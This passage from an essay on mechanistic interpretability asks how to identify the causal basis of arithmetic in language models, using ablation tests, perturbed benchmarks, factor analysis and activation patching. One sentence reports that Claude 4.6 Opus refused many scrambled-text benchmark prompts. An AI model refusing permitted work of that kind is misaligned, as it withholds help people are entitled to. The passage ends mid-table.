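Franklin-Hall (2016), in *High-Level Explanation and the Interventionist's Variables Problem*, objects that proportionality can favor explanations so general that they are nearly vacuous. "It has whatever makes a model add correctly" is true of every model that adds correctly and of no others, but it only restates the ability it is supposed to explain. Gebharter and Eronen (2023), in *Quantifying Proportionality and the Limits of Higher-Level Causation and Explanation*, go further and find proportionality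 irrelevant to whether higher-level causes are autonomous. Elliott Sober, whose argument Ross recounts in *Multiple Realizability, a Causal Perspective*, regards the amount of detail in an explanation as a matter of taste.

*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues against assuming that each model has one correct division into parts, though researchers who study the insides of models often write as if it did. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without treating only one of them as the real mechanism. The most useful level for studying a model depends on the aim, such as controlling its outputs or predicting how it will handle new problems. Choosing a level to suit the aim seems the best policy for mathematical ability as well, but whether a change at the chosen level changes the model's answers to sums is a matter of fact.

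### Why removal is not enough

If we cut the computer's power cable, the model stops adding. The cable passes a simple interventionist test, since cutting it changes whether 95 appears on the screen. But cutting it also stops everything else the model does, and the cable doesn't explain why the answer is 95 rather than 85.

A subtler case is a model that splits numbers into single digits and has had its embedding for "7" replaced with random numbers. Suppose the model now fails every sum with a 7 in it and no others. That is 36% of the 8,100 sums of two numbers from 10 to 99. The model's addition mechanism may still be intact but not receive the right digit, although the embedding looks like part of that mechanism because the damage causes so many wrong sums and doesn't affect the model's French. One way to check is to write "seven" as a word, which has its own embedding. If the model then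 gets the sums right, the damage prevented the digit from reaching the mechanism without changing the mechanism itself.

Removing part of a model can therefore destroy an ability without revealing that ability's causal basis. A stronger case for a causal basis needs five tests. Let $C$ be the proposed basis, such as a set of attention heads, $A$ the intact model's accuracy on addition, and $g$ the accuracy of guessing.

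The test of necessity is the familiar one. The experimenter carries out an ablation, which removes the contribution of $C$ by setting it to zero or to its average over many inputs, and measures the new accuracy $A_{-C}$. The share of the ability that disappears is

$$N = \frac{A - A_{-C}}{A - g}.$$

To test sufficiency, the experimenter leaves $C$ working and replaces the contributions of its rivals with averages. If the accuracy is then $A_C$, the share of the ability that remains is

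$$S = \frac{A_C - g}{A - g}.$$

No small part of a transformer is sufficient by itself, so a value of $S$ means little unless the experimenter also lists the other parts that were left running, such as the embeddings and the unembedding.

Specificity requires $N - N_{\text{control}}$ to be large, where $N_{\text{control}}$ is the share of some other ability that the same ablation removes. This difference is zero for the power cable. Generality requires the effect to hold for every kind of problem that the capability covers, including sums with and without carrying, longer numbers, and problems not used to choose $C$. A strict measure is the smallest value of $N$ among these kinds, since the average could be high even if $C$ is irrelevant to one of them.

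A candidate passes the last test, uniqueness, if no different candidate does equally well on the other four. If two sets of heads, or two procedures, pass those four with similar scores and aren't two descriptions of the same thing, the evidence isn't enough to identify the basis. An experimenter can compare only the candidates that someone has thought of, although some formal results cover when a unique answer is possible.

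### An invented experiment

Suppose researchers suspect that five attention heads are responsible for two-digit addition in a model. They remove these five and, for comparison, separately remove many random sets of five. They also test the model on copying two-digit numbers and on French spelling. The accuracies below are invented.

| Condition | Addition | Copying numbers | French spelling |
|---|---|---|---|
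| Intact model | 96% | 99% | 94% |
| Five suspected heads removed | 21% | 97% | 93% |
| Five random heads removed (average) | 94% | 98% | 92% |
| Embedding of "7" damaged | 61% | 79% | 94% |
| Power cable cut | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Guessing almost never gives the right sum, so $g$ is close to zero. For the suspected heads, $N$ is $(96-21)/96$, or 78%, compared with 2% for the random sets. The same heads account for only 1% of the model's spelling ability, so the specificity is 77 percentage points. The random sets show that losing just any five heads doesn't ruin addition. This is a fairly weak test, because many heads may do little for any task. A stronger test would compare the suspected heads with five others that matter as much to the model's overall performance.

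The choice of control task also matters. Damaging the embedding removes 36% of the model's addition ability and none of its spelling ability, so with spelling as the only control, the damage looks specific to addition. A number-copying control shows that it isn't, because a model that can't read a 7 can't copy one either. The suspected heads hardly affect copying, so they probably do more than bring in the digits.

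These figures still don't measure sufficiency or generality. If accuracy without the five heads is 30% on sums that need no carry from the units and 10% on sums that do, then $N$ is 69% for the first kind and 90% for the second, so the heads matter for both. If the model scores only 3% with only these heads working, they are an important part of the basis but not all of it.

### When a backup takes over

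Now suppose that the model has two groups of heads, either of which can detect a carry, and that a later layer adds 1 to the tens if at least one group is active. In another invented set of results, accuracy is 96% with both groups intact, 96% with either one removed, and 21% with both removed. The necessity test gives each group a score of zero, although together they account for most of the ability.

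The older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives a similar case in which a stone breaks a window that a football would have broken a moment later. The window would have broken without the stone, but the stone still caused the break. Similarly, a model may contain a component that does nothing until another one fails. Researchers have observed this kind of compensation in language models and call it self-repair.

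The two cases need different experiments. If the backup is normally idle, the experimenter can hold it at its idle value while removing the main component, and accuracy will fall. If both groups are always active, holding one at its usual value only preserves the right answer, so the experimenter has to remove both. The sufficiency test helps in this second case, because each group should pass it when the other is off. Mackie's account of the fire also fits, since each group is part of a set of conditions that is sufficient for carrying, even though another set would have been sufficient too.

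Testing every combination of components soon becomes impractical. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads has 1,024 heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples, and a backup may also involve MLPs. Experimenters therefore need some idea of which components could replace one another before removing any.

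## What right and wrong answers alone reveal about inner causes

Outside researchers can use many language models only through a company's website or programming interface. They can choose the prompt and read the answer, but they can't remove an attention head. They can still run controlled experiments by altering the problem. If changing 36 to 37 in the problem changes the model's answer from 95 to 96, the number is a cause of the answer in the interventionist sense. These experiments identify causes in the prompt, but they give only indirect evidence about causes inside the model, by ruling out methods that would have produced different answers.

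### Changing the numbers, the operation and the wording

A word problem about a man who has 12 trees and plants 13 more contains two numbers $n$, an operation $o$ (addition) and some wording $s$ that doesn't affect the result. Stolfo, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *A Causal Framework to Quantify the Robustness of Mathematical Reasoning*, arranged these in a causal graph, a diagram in which an arrow means one variable directly affects another. For a sound solver, the numbers and the operation determine the correct result $c = f_o(n)$, which alone determines the answer $r$. The graph for a real model may have extra arrows that run directly from the numbers or the wording to the answer. For example, the model might favour certain answers whenever a problem contains the number 100.

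To measure the extra arrow from the numbers, the experimenter changes them in two ways. Replacing them at random gives their total effect, which we can measure as the probability that the answer changes. Replacing them only with numbers that have the same correct result, such as 10 and 15 for 12 and 13, gives their direct effect:

$$\text{total} = P(r' \neq r \mid n' \text{ random}), \qquad \text{direct} = P(r' \neq r \mid n' \text{ random},\ f_o(n') = f_o(n)).$$

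A model that always adds correctly has a direct effect of zero and a total effect close to 1. Stolfo's group tested the wording in a similar way, by changing the story but keeping the operation the same. The operation is harder to isolate, because turning an addition problem into a subtraction problem also changes the words, so they compared the effect of changing the whole text with the effect of changing only the story.

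The direct effect identifies the model that never carries, which passed Harding and Sharadin's test at 23 + 34. Replacing 23 + 34 with 28 + 29 leaves the correct sum at 57 but changes the model's answer from 57 to 47. Of the 58 ordered pairs of whole numbers that add up to 57, the model gets 48 right and outputs 47 for the other ten, so its answer changes 29% of the time when one randomly chosen pair replaces another.

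Stolfo and colleagues tested thirteen GPT-type models, all from 2022 or earlier. Several of the smaller models changed their answers about as often when the correct result stayed the same as when it changed. The best model, GPT-3 Davinci-003, changed its answer in only 17% of the replacements that preserved the result, but this rose to 87% on problems with three numbers.

The number 25 appears nowhere in the problem about trees, so the arrow from the correct result to the answer stands for some computation in the model that keeps track of the sum. The arrow does not identify that computation, since a complete table of sums and a procedure for column addition would both have a direct effect of zero.

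### GSM-Symbolic and its successors

The best-known experiment with altered problems started from GSM8K, a public test of grade-school arithmetic word problems. Because the test is public, its problems may be in models' training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates and generated 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers but the same solution steps. For another set, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. They tested 25 models, four of which appear here.

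| Model | 100 original problems | Variants | Variants with an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53% | 41.4% | 11.2% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average, but they still count toward the total of 190. Two of the models subtracted them and answered 185. Mirzadeh and colleagues took such results as support for the hypothesis that models imitate solution steps from their training data instead of reasoning logically.

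That claim about inner causes depends first on the drops being real. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) disputed the statistics in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*. In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh's group accepted that their results would not be significant under the critics' assumptions, but they preferred their own assumptions.

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the models. Fifty variants of one problem are not fifty independent problems, so they gave each template $q$ its own baseline difficulty $u_q$ and fitted

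$$\log \frac{P(\text{correct})}{1 - P(\text{correct})} = u_q + \beta v + \gamma m,$$

where $v$ is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original. The last term allows for larger numbers, with $m$ as the sum of the base-10 logarithms of the whole numbers in the problem (3.3 for a problem that contains 36 and 59). Without that term, only 8 of the 20 models did significantly worse on the variants. The variants also turned out to contain larger numbers than the originals, and allowing for this removed the significance in four of the eight.

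A drop that isn't statistically significant may still be real. A score of 90% on 100 problems has a standard error of 3 percentage points, so a test with so few original problems can easily miss a small decline. But the reanalysis undermines the idea that one defect explains all the results. Phi-2's drop disappeared when Długosz and colleagues had it write short programs for a computer to run, which points to trouble with arithmetic. Gemma-2b's drop disappeared when the worked examples in the prompt listed the known quantities before solving, which suggests trouble keeping track of which number belongs to what. Reliance on learned patterns seemed the best explanation for only two models. Długosz and colleagues present these explanations as hypotheses and say that confirming them would require looking inside the models.

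The same remedy does not work everywhere, either. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that a method based on writing code was the least robust on GSM-Symbolic. The model it tested already did the arithmetic reliably in written reasoning, and if it translated a problem into code incorrectly, the computer ran the wrong program.

Models from 2025 and 2026 do much better on altered grade-school problems, though not on every kind of alteration. *MathRobust-LV* (2025) still found a drop on GSM-Symbolic in every model it tested. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested the effect of the irrelevant clauses on GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Mirzadeh's group had not released their clauses, so this study used new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. These at first produced a similar drop. GPT-5.5 then removed the clauses that a reasonable reader might take into account, which left 117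 of 945. On those, accuracy fell by at most two percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero.

On this reading, a model that subtracts the small kiwis has made a sensible guess about why anyone would mention them. That is plausible for many of the clauses, but a language model did the filtering, and it may have discarded exactly those clauses that mislead language models. This worry is less serious because a second model, acting as judge, kept 36% of the clauses instead of 12% and the drop was again indistinguishable from zero, though human judges would settle the question better.

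In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) altered the 100 original problems in seven ways, each at five levels. OpenAI's o4-mini scored 98% on the originals. With new wording, typos, odd formatting or irrelevant sentences, it scored between 96% and 99%, where larger changes to the text counted for more. Irrelevant sentences lowered the older GPT-4o-mini's score from 89% to 68%.

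When a problem had an impossible premise, both models, along with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, pointed this out only 7 or 8% of the time and otherwise usually calculated a number. The small model Phi4-mini did so 47% of the time. Golsefid's prompt told every model to return a number, so these failures may come partly from that instruction and not from an inability to notice the impossibility.

Results on harder mathematics are more mixed. In *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026) used problems from the AIME, an American competition for school students. They scrambled the text in thirteen reversible ways, such as spelling every word backwards, and told the models how to undo the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still performed well, while models with public parameters lost up to 54% of their accuracy on average. Claude 4.6 Opus refused many of the prompts, but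 these refusals are little evidence of whether it could solve the problems. *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) reports that frontier models also lose accuracy when olympiad-style problems are altered, including by renaming variables and adding irrelevant information.

A model that fails on scrambled text may be unable to unscramble it, so Golikov and colleagues also gave models several ordinary problems in a row and marked only the last. The models with public parameters still did worse than on a single problem. The researchers proposed that attention heads spread their weight over the working for earlier problems. To check this, they had to measure the attention weights, which can't be inferred from the answers.

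### What particular mistakes give away

The answer 185 is more informative than the fact that it is wrong. It is five less than the correct 190, and there were five small kiwis, so a needless subtraction explains it better than an addition error. In another of Mirzadeh and colleagues' problems, o1-preview answered $261.90 for school supplies that cost $291. That is exactly 90% of the correct total, and the problem mentioned that prices had been 10% lower the year before. In both cases, the written solution shows the step inferred from the answer.

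Errors can also help distinguish methods when a model shows no written working. Consider three imaginary models that add two-digit numbers. The first adds column by column but sometimes fails to carry. The second only estimates the sum, to within 2. The third works out the final digit exactly, then picks the number ending in that digit that is closest to a rough estimate. For 36 + 59, an estimate of 89 leads it to 85, and an estimate of 101 leads it to 105.

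| Method | Possible wrong answers to 36 + 59 (95) | Possible wrong answers to 32 + 57 (89) |
|---|---|---|
| Column addition that sometimes drops the carry | 85 | none |
| Estimate to within 2 | 93, 94, 96, 97 | 87, 88, 90, 91 |
| Exact last digit with a rough estimate | 85, 105 | 79, 99 |

An answer of 96 to the first sum fits only the estimator, while 85 fits only the other two. Suppose a model makes twelve errors on sums that need a carry, each ten too low. Dropping the carry would produce all twelve. If the last-digit method errs in either direction equally often, the probability that all twelve of its errors would be too low is $(1/2)^{12}$, or 1 in 4,096. But its estimates might tend to be too low, in which case it would produce the same twelve errors. The experimenter should therefore try sums such as 32 + 57, which have no carry to drop.

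A model that adds perfectly makes no errors to compare. If its probabilities are available, its second-choice answers may help show how it adds, since a model whose second choice is 85 probably works differently from one whose second choice is 96. Stolfo and colleagues looked at such probabilities in a small model, DistilGPT-2, and found that it favoured certain results, such as 10, 20 and 30, which looks more like a preference for round numbers than a procedure for adding.

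### Factors behind many scores

Instead of studying one model's answers closely, researchers can compare the scores of thousands of models. If those that do well on one mathematics test also do well on others, a shared ability may be responsible. Psychologists look for such abilities in people with the latent factor model,

$$x = Lf + e.$$

Here $x$ lists one model's scores on all the tests, $f$ is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities, or factors, and $e$ is the part of each score specific to its test. The table $L$ contains the loadings, which measure how strongly each score depends on each factor. Researchers observe only $x$ and use software to find the loadings that best reproduce the correlations between tests. With a single factor and standardised scores, the correlation between two tests should equal the product of their loadings. Loadings of 0.9 for addition, 0.8 for word problems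 and 0.5 for spelling would give a correlation of 0.72 between addition and word problems, 0.45 between addition and spelling, and 0.40 between word problems and spelling.

The equation looks like a description of abilities producing scores, but a good fit doesn't establish that. For any invertible matrix $M$ of the right size,

$$Lf = (LM)(M^{-1}f),$$

so a different set of factors with different loadings reproduces the scores equally well. Researchers choose between them by convention, for instance by preferring a solution in which each test depends mainly on one factor.

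To show that a factor causes test scores, researchers would have to change it in a model, hold other influences fixed, and find that every score moved in proportion to its loading on the factor. For example, raising an arithmetic factor should improve addition but not spelling. Researchers can't make that change without knowing what in the model the factor corresponds to, and test scores don't contain this information. Even if a factor does cause differences between models, it need not be a process inside any one of them, as Borsboom and colleagues argued about people.

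Kearns applied factor models to the scores of 4,395 language models on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. In the standard factor model, one of five factors accounted for 72% of the variance the five explained together, and 15 of the 19 subtasks loaded most heavily on it. Language models with more parameters tended to score higher on this factor, and parameter count accounted for 47% of its variation. Kearns concludes that this factor is a stand-in for model size.

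In Kearns's alternative model, size influences the factors, and scores rise with ability along an S-shaped curve instead of a straight line. Two large factors, with 41% and 36% of the shared variance, then replace the dominant one. Kearns says that including size showed the dominant factor was illusory. But another model in the thesis uses the S-shaped curve without any information about size and gives almost the same split, 41% and 37%. The curve therefore seems to be the main reason that two factors replace one.

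An earlier study by Ilić and Gignac, which Kearns describes, reached the opposite conclusion. They found a general factor in the scores of 591 models, with an average loading of 0.81, that accounted for about 66% of the variance. They named it "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor that psychologists find in human intelligence tests. Kearns regards this factor as a proxy for size too, although size explained only 25% of its variation. Better training data or an ability that really is general could account for much of the rest, but we can't determine which from correlations between scores alone.

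Developers can at least set a model's size, and larger models tend to score higher. But size does not explain mathematical ability specifically, because it affects nearly every subtask. Kearns's data are also of little use for studying mathematics in particular. The subtasks include counting objects, but the public leaderboard that supplied the scores did not report the collection's arithmetic task for all models. In a smaller study of 29 models, Burnell and colleagues found a "Reasoning" factor with high loadings on GSM8K and another mathematics test. The factor also had a high loading on BBQ, a test of social bias, so it is hardly purely mathematical.

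Kearns says the results provide "no rigorous basis on which I can claim causality" and suggests that later studies intervene on the circuits inside models.

### Same answers, different methods

None of these methods can distinguish a model that uses a complete table of two-digit sums from one that adds digit by digit, carrying when needed, as long as the problems stay within the table. Neither model makes errors to analyse, and their equal scores give them the same position on any factor. Three-digit sums might distinguish them, but only if the first model has no other method for longer numbers. No such experiment could distinguish two models that gave the same answers with the same probabilities to every prompt.

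A model's answers can still rule out a method that would have produced different ones. If a model reliably gets 36 + 59 and similar sums right, it doesn't simply ignore carries. If it stays accurate when the names and numbers in a problem change, it isn't just reciting a stored answer to the original. A model that correctly adds randomly chosen ten-digit numbers isn't looking up whole sums in a table.

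These results rule out a method as the whole explanation, but it may still be part of the explanation. A model that always adds exactly can't be relying on estimates alone, though it may still use them. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, has a pathway that estimates the rough size of a sum.

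## Locating arithmetic by intervening on activations

Anyone who has a model's parameters can run it and change its activations as it runs. Ablation, the simplest such change, shows whether the model depends on a component but not what information the component carries. Activation patching is more selective. It replaces a component's activation with its activation from another prompt, so the component passes on information about a different problem.

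### Swapping activations between two sums

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the usual procedure for intervening on activations. It can be applied to the prompts "36 + 59 =" and "36 + 52 =", whose answers are 95 and 88, in a model that has one token for each number. The experimenter runs the model on the first prompt and saves its activations. She then runs it on the second, but replaces the activation of one component at one token with the saved one, and the later layers use the replacement. If the probability of 95 rises, the component carries information about 59 or about something the model has computed from it. She repeats this for every component and token to find where such information affects the answer.

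Patching has no effect at "36" or "+", where the activations are identical for both prompts because heads can't draw on later tokens.

The swap can also go the other way, from 36 + 52 into 36 + 59. Here are invented probabilities for one attention head at "=".

| Prompt | Source of the head's activation | Probability of 95 | Probability of 88 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59 | 36 + 59 | 0.90 | 0.01 |
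| 36 + 59 | 36 + 52 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| 36 + 52 | 36 + 59 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| 36 + 52 | 36 + 52 | 0.02 | 0.80 |

Causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics, divides the total effect of a cause into parts that pass through different intermediate variables. Let $x$ be 36 + 59 and $x'$ be 36 + 52. Let $Y(x)$ be the probability of 95 on $x$, and $Y(x, M(x'))$ the same probability when the head $M$ has its activation from $x'$. The total effect of changing the prompt is

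$$Y(x) - Y(x') = 0.90 - 0.02 = 0.88.$$

The indirect effect is the part that passes through the head, and there are two ways to measure it:

$$\text{denoising} = Y(x', M(x)) - Y(x') = 0.08, \qquad \text{noising} = Y(x) - Y(x, M(x')) = 0.40.$$

Denoising tests whether the head's information is sufficient to restore the answer 95, and noising tests whether that information is necessary to keep it. This head looks minor under denoising but important under noising. *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) shows that the gap between the two measures, here 0.32, is an interaction, which measures how much the head's effect depends on activations in the rest of the model.

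Suppose one head brings the tens digit of 59 to "=" and another brings the units digit. Restoring either head alone doesn't produce 95, but corrupting either one prevents the correct answer, so their interaction is positive. The interaction is negative when two groups of heads can each detect a carry, because either group is enough. Denoising one component at a time can therefore miss components that work together, and noising one at a time can miss backups.

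Sufficiency is also easy to achieve by patching late in the model. Copying the whole residual stream at "=" after the last layer would completely restore the answer, 95, but would not show where the model did the addition.

### Choosing what to swap in

Patching detects only components whose activations differ between the two prompts. A component that recognises the task as addition has much the same activation for 36 + 59 and 36 + 52, so swapping that activation has little effect even if the model depends on the component. If one prompt had a minus sign instead of a plus, patching would detect it. Comparing 36 + 59 with 40 + 55, which is also 95, would miss any component that carries only the result.

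The results also depend on how much the prompts differ. Vaidyanathan's group ranked attention heads by noising and by denoising. In GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 144 heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. The correlation was 0.513 on a task with a larger difference between prompts, which required completing a date range with a later year, and it fell to 0.10 in the larger GPT-2 XL. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) also found that changing different names in the same sentence identified different heads.

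Ablation raises a similar problem, because the experimenter must choose a replacement value. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, treat these choices as different doses of the same intervention. Suppose a neuron's activation is 7 on 36 + 59 and 5 on 36 + 52. Replacing the first activation with the second lowers it by 2, but setting it to zero lowers it by 7, a dose 3.5 times as large. If the neuron's activation is never near zero on ordinary sums, the model's errors may come from later layers receiving a value outside its normal range.

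Two studies of arithmetic suggest how much this choice can matter. *Interpreting the Latent Structure of Operator Precedence in Language Models* (2025) found that ablating attention in the first layer of LLaMA 3.2-3B led to wrong answers in 95.7% of cases. This may not mean that the numbers in a problem must start to interact there, since *All for One* (Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues, 2025) found that Llama-3-8B could add three numbers without any such interaction in roughly the first half of its 32 layers.

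They replaced each token's vector at the end of those layers with its average over many sums that had the same token in the same position. This average keeps processing that is the same for every sum but erases information about the other numbers in this one. Cruder replacements, such as copying the embeddings past the early layers, ruined the model's answers. The two studies used different models and problems, so they don't contradict each other. The early layers plausibly do general preparation that the model needs, which would explain both results.

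### From the numbers to the result

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, were among the first to apply patching to arithmetic. They worked mainly with GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, and repeated the experiments on Pythia 2.8B, LLaMA 7B and Goat, a version of LLaMA further trained on arithmetic. They gave the models questions such as "How much is 36 plus 59?" and patched the output of each MLP and each attention layer (all its heads together) at each token.

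Their measure of the indirect effect combines two ratios. Patching multiplies the probability of the answer to the problem that supplies the activation by some factor $u$, and divides the probability of the answer to the problem that receives it by some factor $d$. The indirect effect is then

$$\frac{u + d}{2} - 1,$$

which is 0 if patching changes neither probability. For the invented head, the probability of 95 rises from 0.02 to 0.10 and the probability of 88 falls from 0.80 to 0.40, so $u$ is 5, $d$ is 2 and the effect is 2.5. The formula uses ratios, so an answer that was very unlikely at first can produce a very large effect. Stolfo's group took logarithms before comparing parts of the model, which reduces this problem.

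In GPT-J, patching had large effects at the first MLP on the number tokens, at attention layers 11 to 18 on the last token, and at the MLPs around layer 20 on the last token. The group proposed that attention copies information about the numbers to the last token, where the late MLPs use it to compute the result.

One test used pairs of problems with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18, to distinguish components that carry the numbers in the problem from those that carry only the result. Intervening on the first kind should still have an effect, while intervening on the second should have almost none. For unrestricted pairs, the last-token MLPs in the second half of GPT-J accounted for 40.2% of the log-transformed effect of all MLPs. This fell to 4.4% when the answers matched. In the other three models, the share fell from 33–44% to 5–8%. The pattern of effects across GPT-J's attention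 layers was much the same in both settings.

This contrast is better evidence than the large effects alone because it suggests that the numbers reach the last token before the result appears there. The contrast doesn't show which procedure the MLPs follow. Later work found evidence of the same route in newer models. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) found attention layers with this role in LLaMA3-8B, LLaMA3-70B and Olmo 2 7B. In the study of operator precedence, whenever the result of a first step became the model's leading candidate, it did so just after an MLP.

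Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, compared GPT-NeoX-20B, which got 79% of their harder additions right, with GPT-2 XL, which got none right. They mainly used early decoding, which applies the unembedding to the residual stream partway through the model to see which token ranks highest. In GPT-NeoX-20B, the numbers from the problem rose to the top rank only after attention layers, never after MLPs, and the correct result emerged around layers 35 to 40 of 44. GPT-2 XL had no such division of labour. The two models also differ in size and training data, so this comparison can't show that the division of labour makes the better model succeed.

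Early decoding only reads activations, so Baeumel and colleagues also swapped attention outputs at the last token between problems that differed in one number or in the operation. Swaps in layers 12 to 19 had the largest effect. In layer 14, swapping in the output from a subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. Early decoding of the same sums had suggested that the operation matters later, because the plus sign stood out only at layer 37.

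A component's output can also favor the correct answer even when the model doesn't need that component to produce it. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes a late attention head whose decoded output ranked the correct answer first for 22% of problems and in the top three for 45%. The head attended mostly to tokens other than the numbers, and accuracy remained perfect when the experimenters removed the head. Either the head does nothing essential for arithmetic or other components can replace it.

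### How little of the model is enough

A stricter test of sufficiency is to disable most of the possible routes and see whether the model can still calculate. Mamidanna's group first used their averages to remove the exchange of information in the early layers. They then stopped every token except the last from attending to the others, though all tokens could still attend to a marker at the start of the text because blocking this severely impaired the model. Finally, they reduced the number of layers in which the last token could attend to the rest of the problem, and found that the model could still calculate with only two.

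Mamidanna and colleagues measured faithfulness, the share of problems the full model gets right that the restricted model also gets right. In Llama-3-8B, the same restricted model reached 99.5% on sums of three numbers, 85% on sums of two numbers, and 71% on products. In the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, the figures for two-number sums and products were 77% and 50%. The route is therefore close to sufficient for three-number sums, the task on which the group found it, but less so for other arithmetic, including two-number sums, which look easier.

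The evidence that this route is also necessary is weaker. Performance collapsed when the averages covered one more early layer, even though all the later layers still worked normally, so the model needs that layer once all the earlier ones have stopped exchanging information. But in the intact model, the earlier layers might make up for its loss.

### Whether the same parts do other work

Stolfo's group ran the same experiments on two other tasks. In one, the model had to repeat a number from a short text about how many of each object Paul has, and in the other it had to recall facts such as which country has Paris as its capital. The late last-token MLPs accounted for 8.7% of the logged effect on the first task and 4.2% on the second, compared with 40.2% for arithmetic.

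They also ranked the individual output dimensions of layer 19's MLP by their effect on each task and compared the top 400. Arithmetic with digits and arithmetic with number words shared half of them. Arithmetic and number retrieval shared 22 or 23%, and arithmetic and facts shared 9 or 10%, as expected by chance. These results show that information takes different routes in different tasks. Nobody in the study removed the arithmetic components, so the results don't show whether the model would still know capitals without them.

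Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, compared ten tasks in five models. For each task, they scored the connections between components with EAP-IG, a fast method that estimates the effect of patching from gradients, which describe how the output responds to small changes. They took the top 2.5% of connections as the task's circuit. They then ran the model on a problem $x$, replacing the activations on every connection outside the circuit with those from a comparison problem $x'$.

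Let $m$ be the score of the right answer to $x$ minus the score of the right answer to $x'$. Faithfulness in this study is

$$F = \frac{m_{\text{circuit}} - m(x')}{m(x) - m(x')},$$

which is 1 if the circuit preserves the whole difference between the two problems and 0 if it preserves none. To see whether two tasks share machinery, Kisako's group applied the circuit for one to the other. These are some of the results for Qwen3-8B.

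| Task used to find the circuit | Faithfulness on arithmetic | Faithfulness on writing an expression in words | Faithfulness on subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic ("2 * 1 + 3") | 0.60 | 0.40 | −0.01 |
| Writing such an expression in words | 0.48 | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Subject-verb agreement ("The keys on the cabinet are") | 0.24 | 0.06 | 1.13 |

The arithmetic circuit does not help with grammar, but it works almost as well on sums written in words as the circuit found on those sums (0.53 against 0.57). Kisako and colleagues conclude that circuits for arithmetic and language are largely separate. The separation seems much less clear for tasks that involve numbers without calculation. A circuit for writing "2 * 1 + 3" in words preserves 0.48 of the difference on arithmetic, while the arithmetic circuit itself preserves only 0.60. Some of this transfer may occur because a circuit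 fixed at 2.5% of connections can include some that writing out an expression doesn't need. The transfer shrank when the group used the smallest circuit that reached 0.85 on its own task.

Even the separation from grammar varies by model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the arithmetic circuit scores 0.25 on agreement, and the agreement circuit scores 0.23 on arithmetic. Comparing these scores with those of random sets of connections would help show whether they reflect shared machinery. All of these tests also measure whether a circuit is sufficient for a task. To show that the arithmetic circuit is specific to arithmetic, an experimenter would have to remove it and check that the model's grammar survives.

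### When other components compensate

The best-studied case of self-repair concerns names. GPT-2 small should continue "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measures the model's success by the margin between the scores of the two names, which is normally 2.57. Removing the three attention heads that do most to produce the right name lowers the margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing both groups lowers it by 1.9 times the sum of their separate effects.

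Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring which heads become more important after they remove the main ones. Their ranking placed a true backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. Their method requires the experimenter to already know which heads are the main ones.

The usual description of backups as dormant may be misleading. Ahmad's group studied how four models judge statements true or false, and weakened the main signal in steps instead of deleting it. A dormant component should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone, but 68 of the 81 components they tested responded in proportion to the change, and 52 of these worked against the main signal. On this account, removing the signal also removes the opposition to it, without switching anything on.

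Data from Vaidyanathan's group suggest that the eight backup heads for the name task don't all behave alike. After the main heads were removed, one went from lowering the margin by 0.36 to raising it by 0.24, much as Ahmad and colleagues would predict. Another's contribution grew from 0.05 to 0.31, and three hardly changed. The data don't settle the disagreement, because two measurements per head aren't enough to tell whether the growth was gradual or sudden.

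None of these experiments involved arithmetic. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) tested five tasks, including two-digit addition, on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Its first remedy for compensation is to hold some later components at their original values while patching others. On the name task, noising ordinarily gave the backups a larger effect (0.74) than the main heads (0.14). With later components held in place, the backups had a smaller effect (0.60) than the main heads (1.16).

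Their second remedy is to patch heads in groups, so that a main head and its backup can fail together. Trying every group is impossible, so their program, JuntaLearner, gives each head a score and draws groups that favour high-scoring heads. It patches each group and adjusts the scores according to how much damage the patch does. The groups shrink as the program runs, from 142 heads to 7 in Llama-3.1-8B, which helps separate the heads that matter from those that just appeared in the same groups.

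The study measures necessity as the damage from patching a circuit divided by the damage from patching every head. To measure specificity, it subtracts the average damage to the other tasks. The table gives averages over all models and tasks, with more weight on small circuits.

| Method | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
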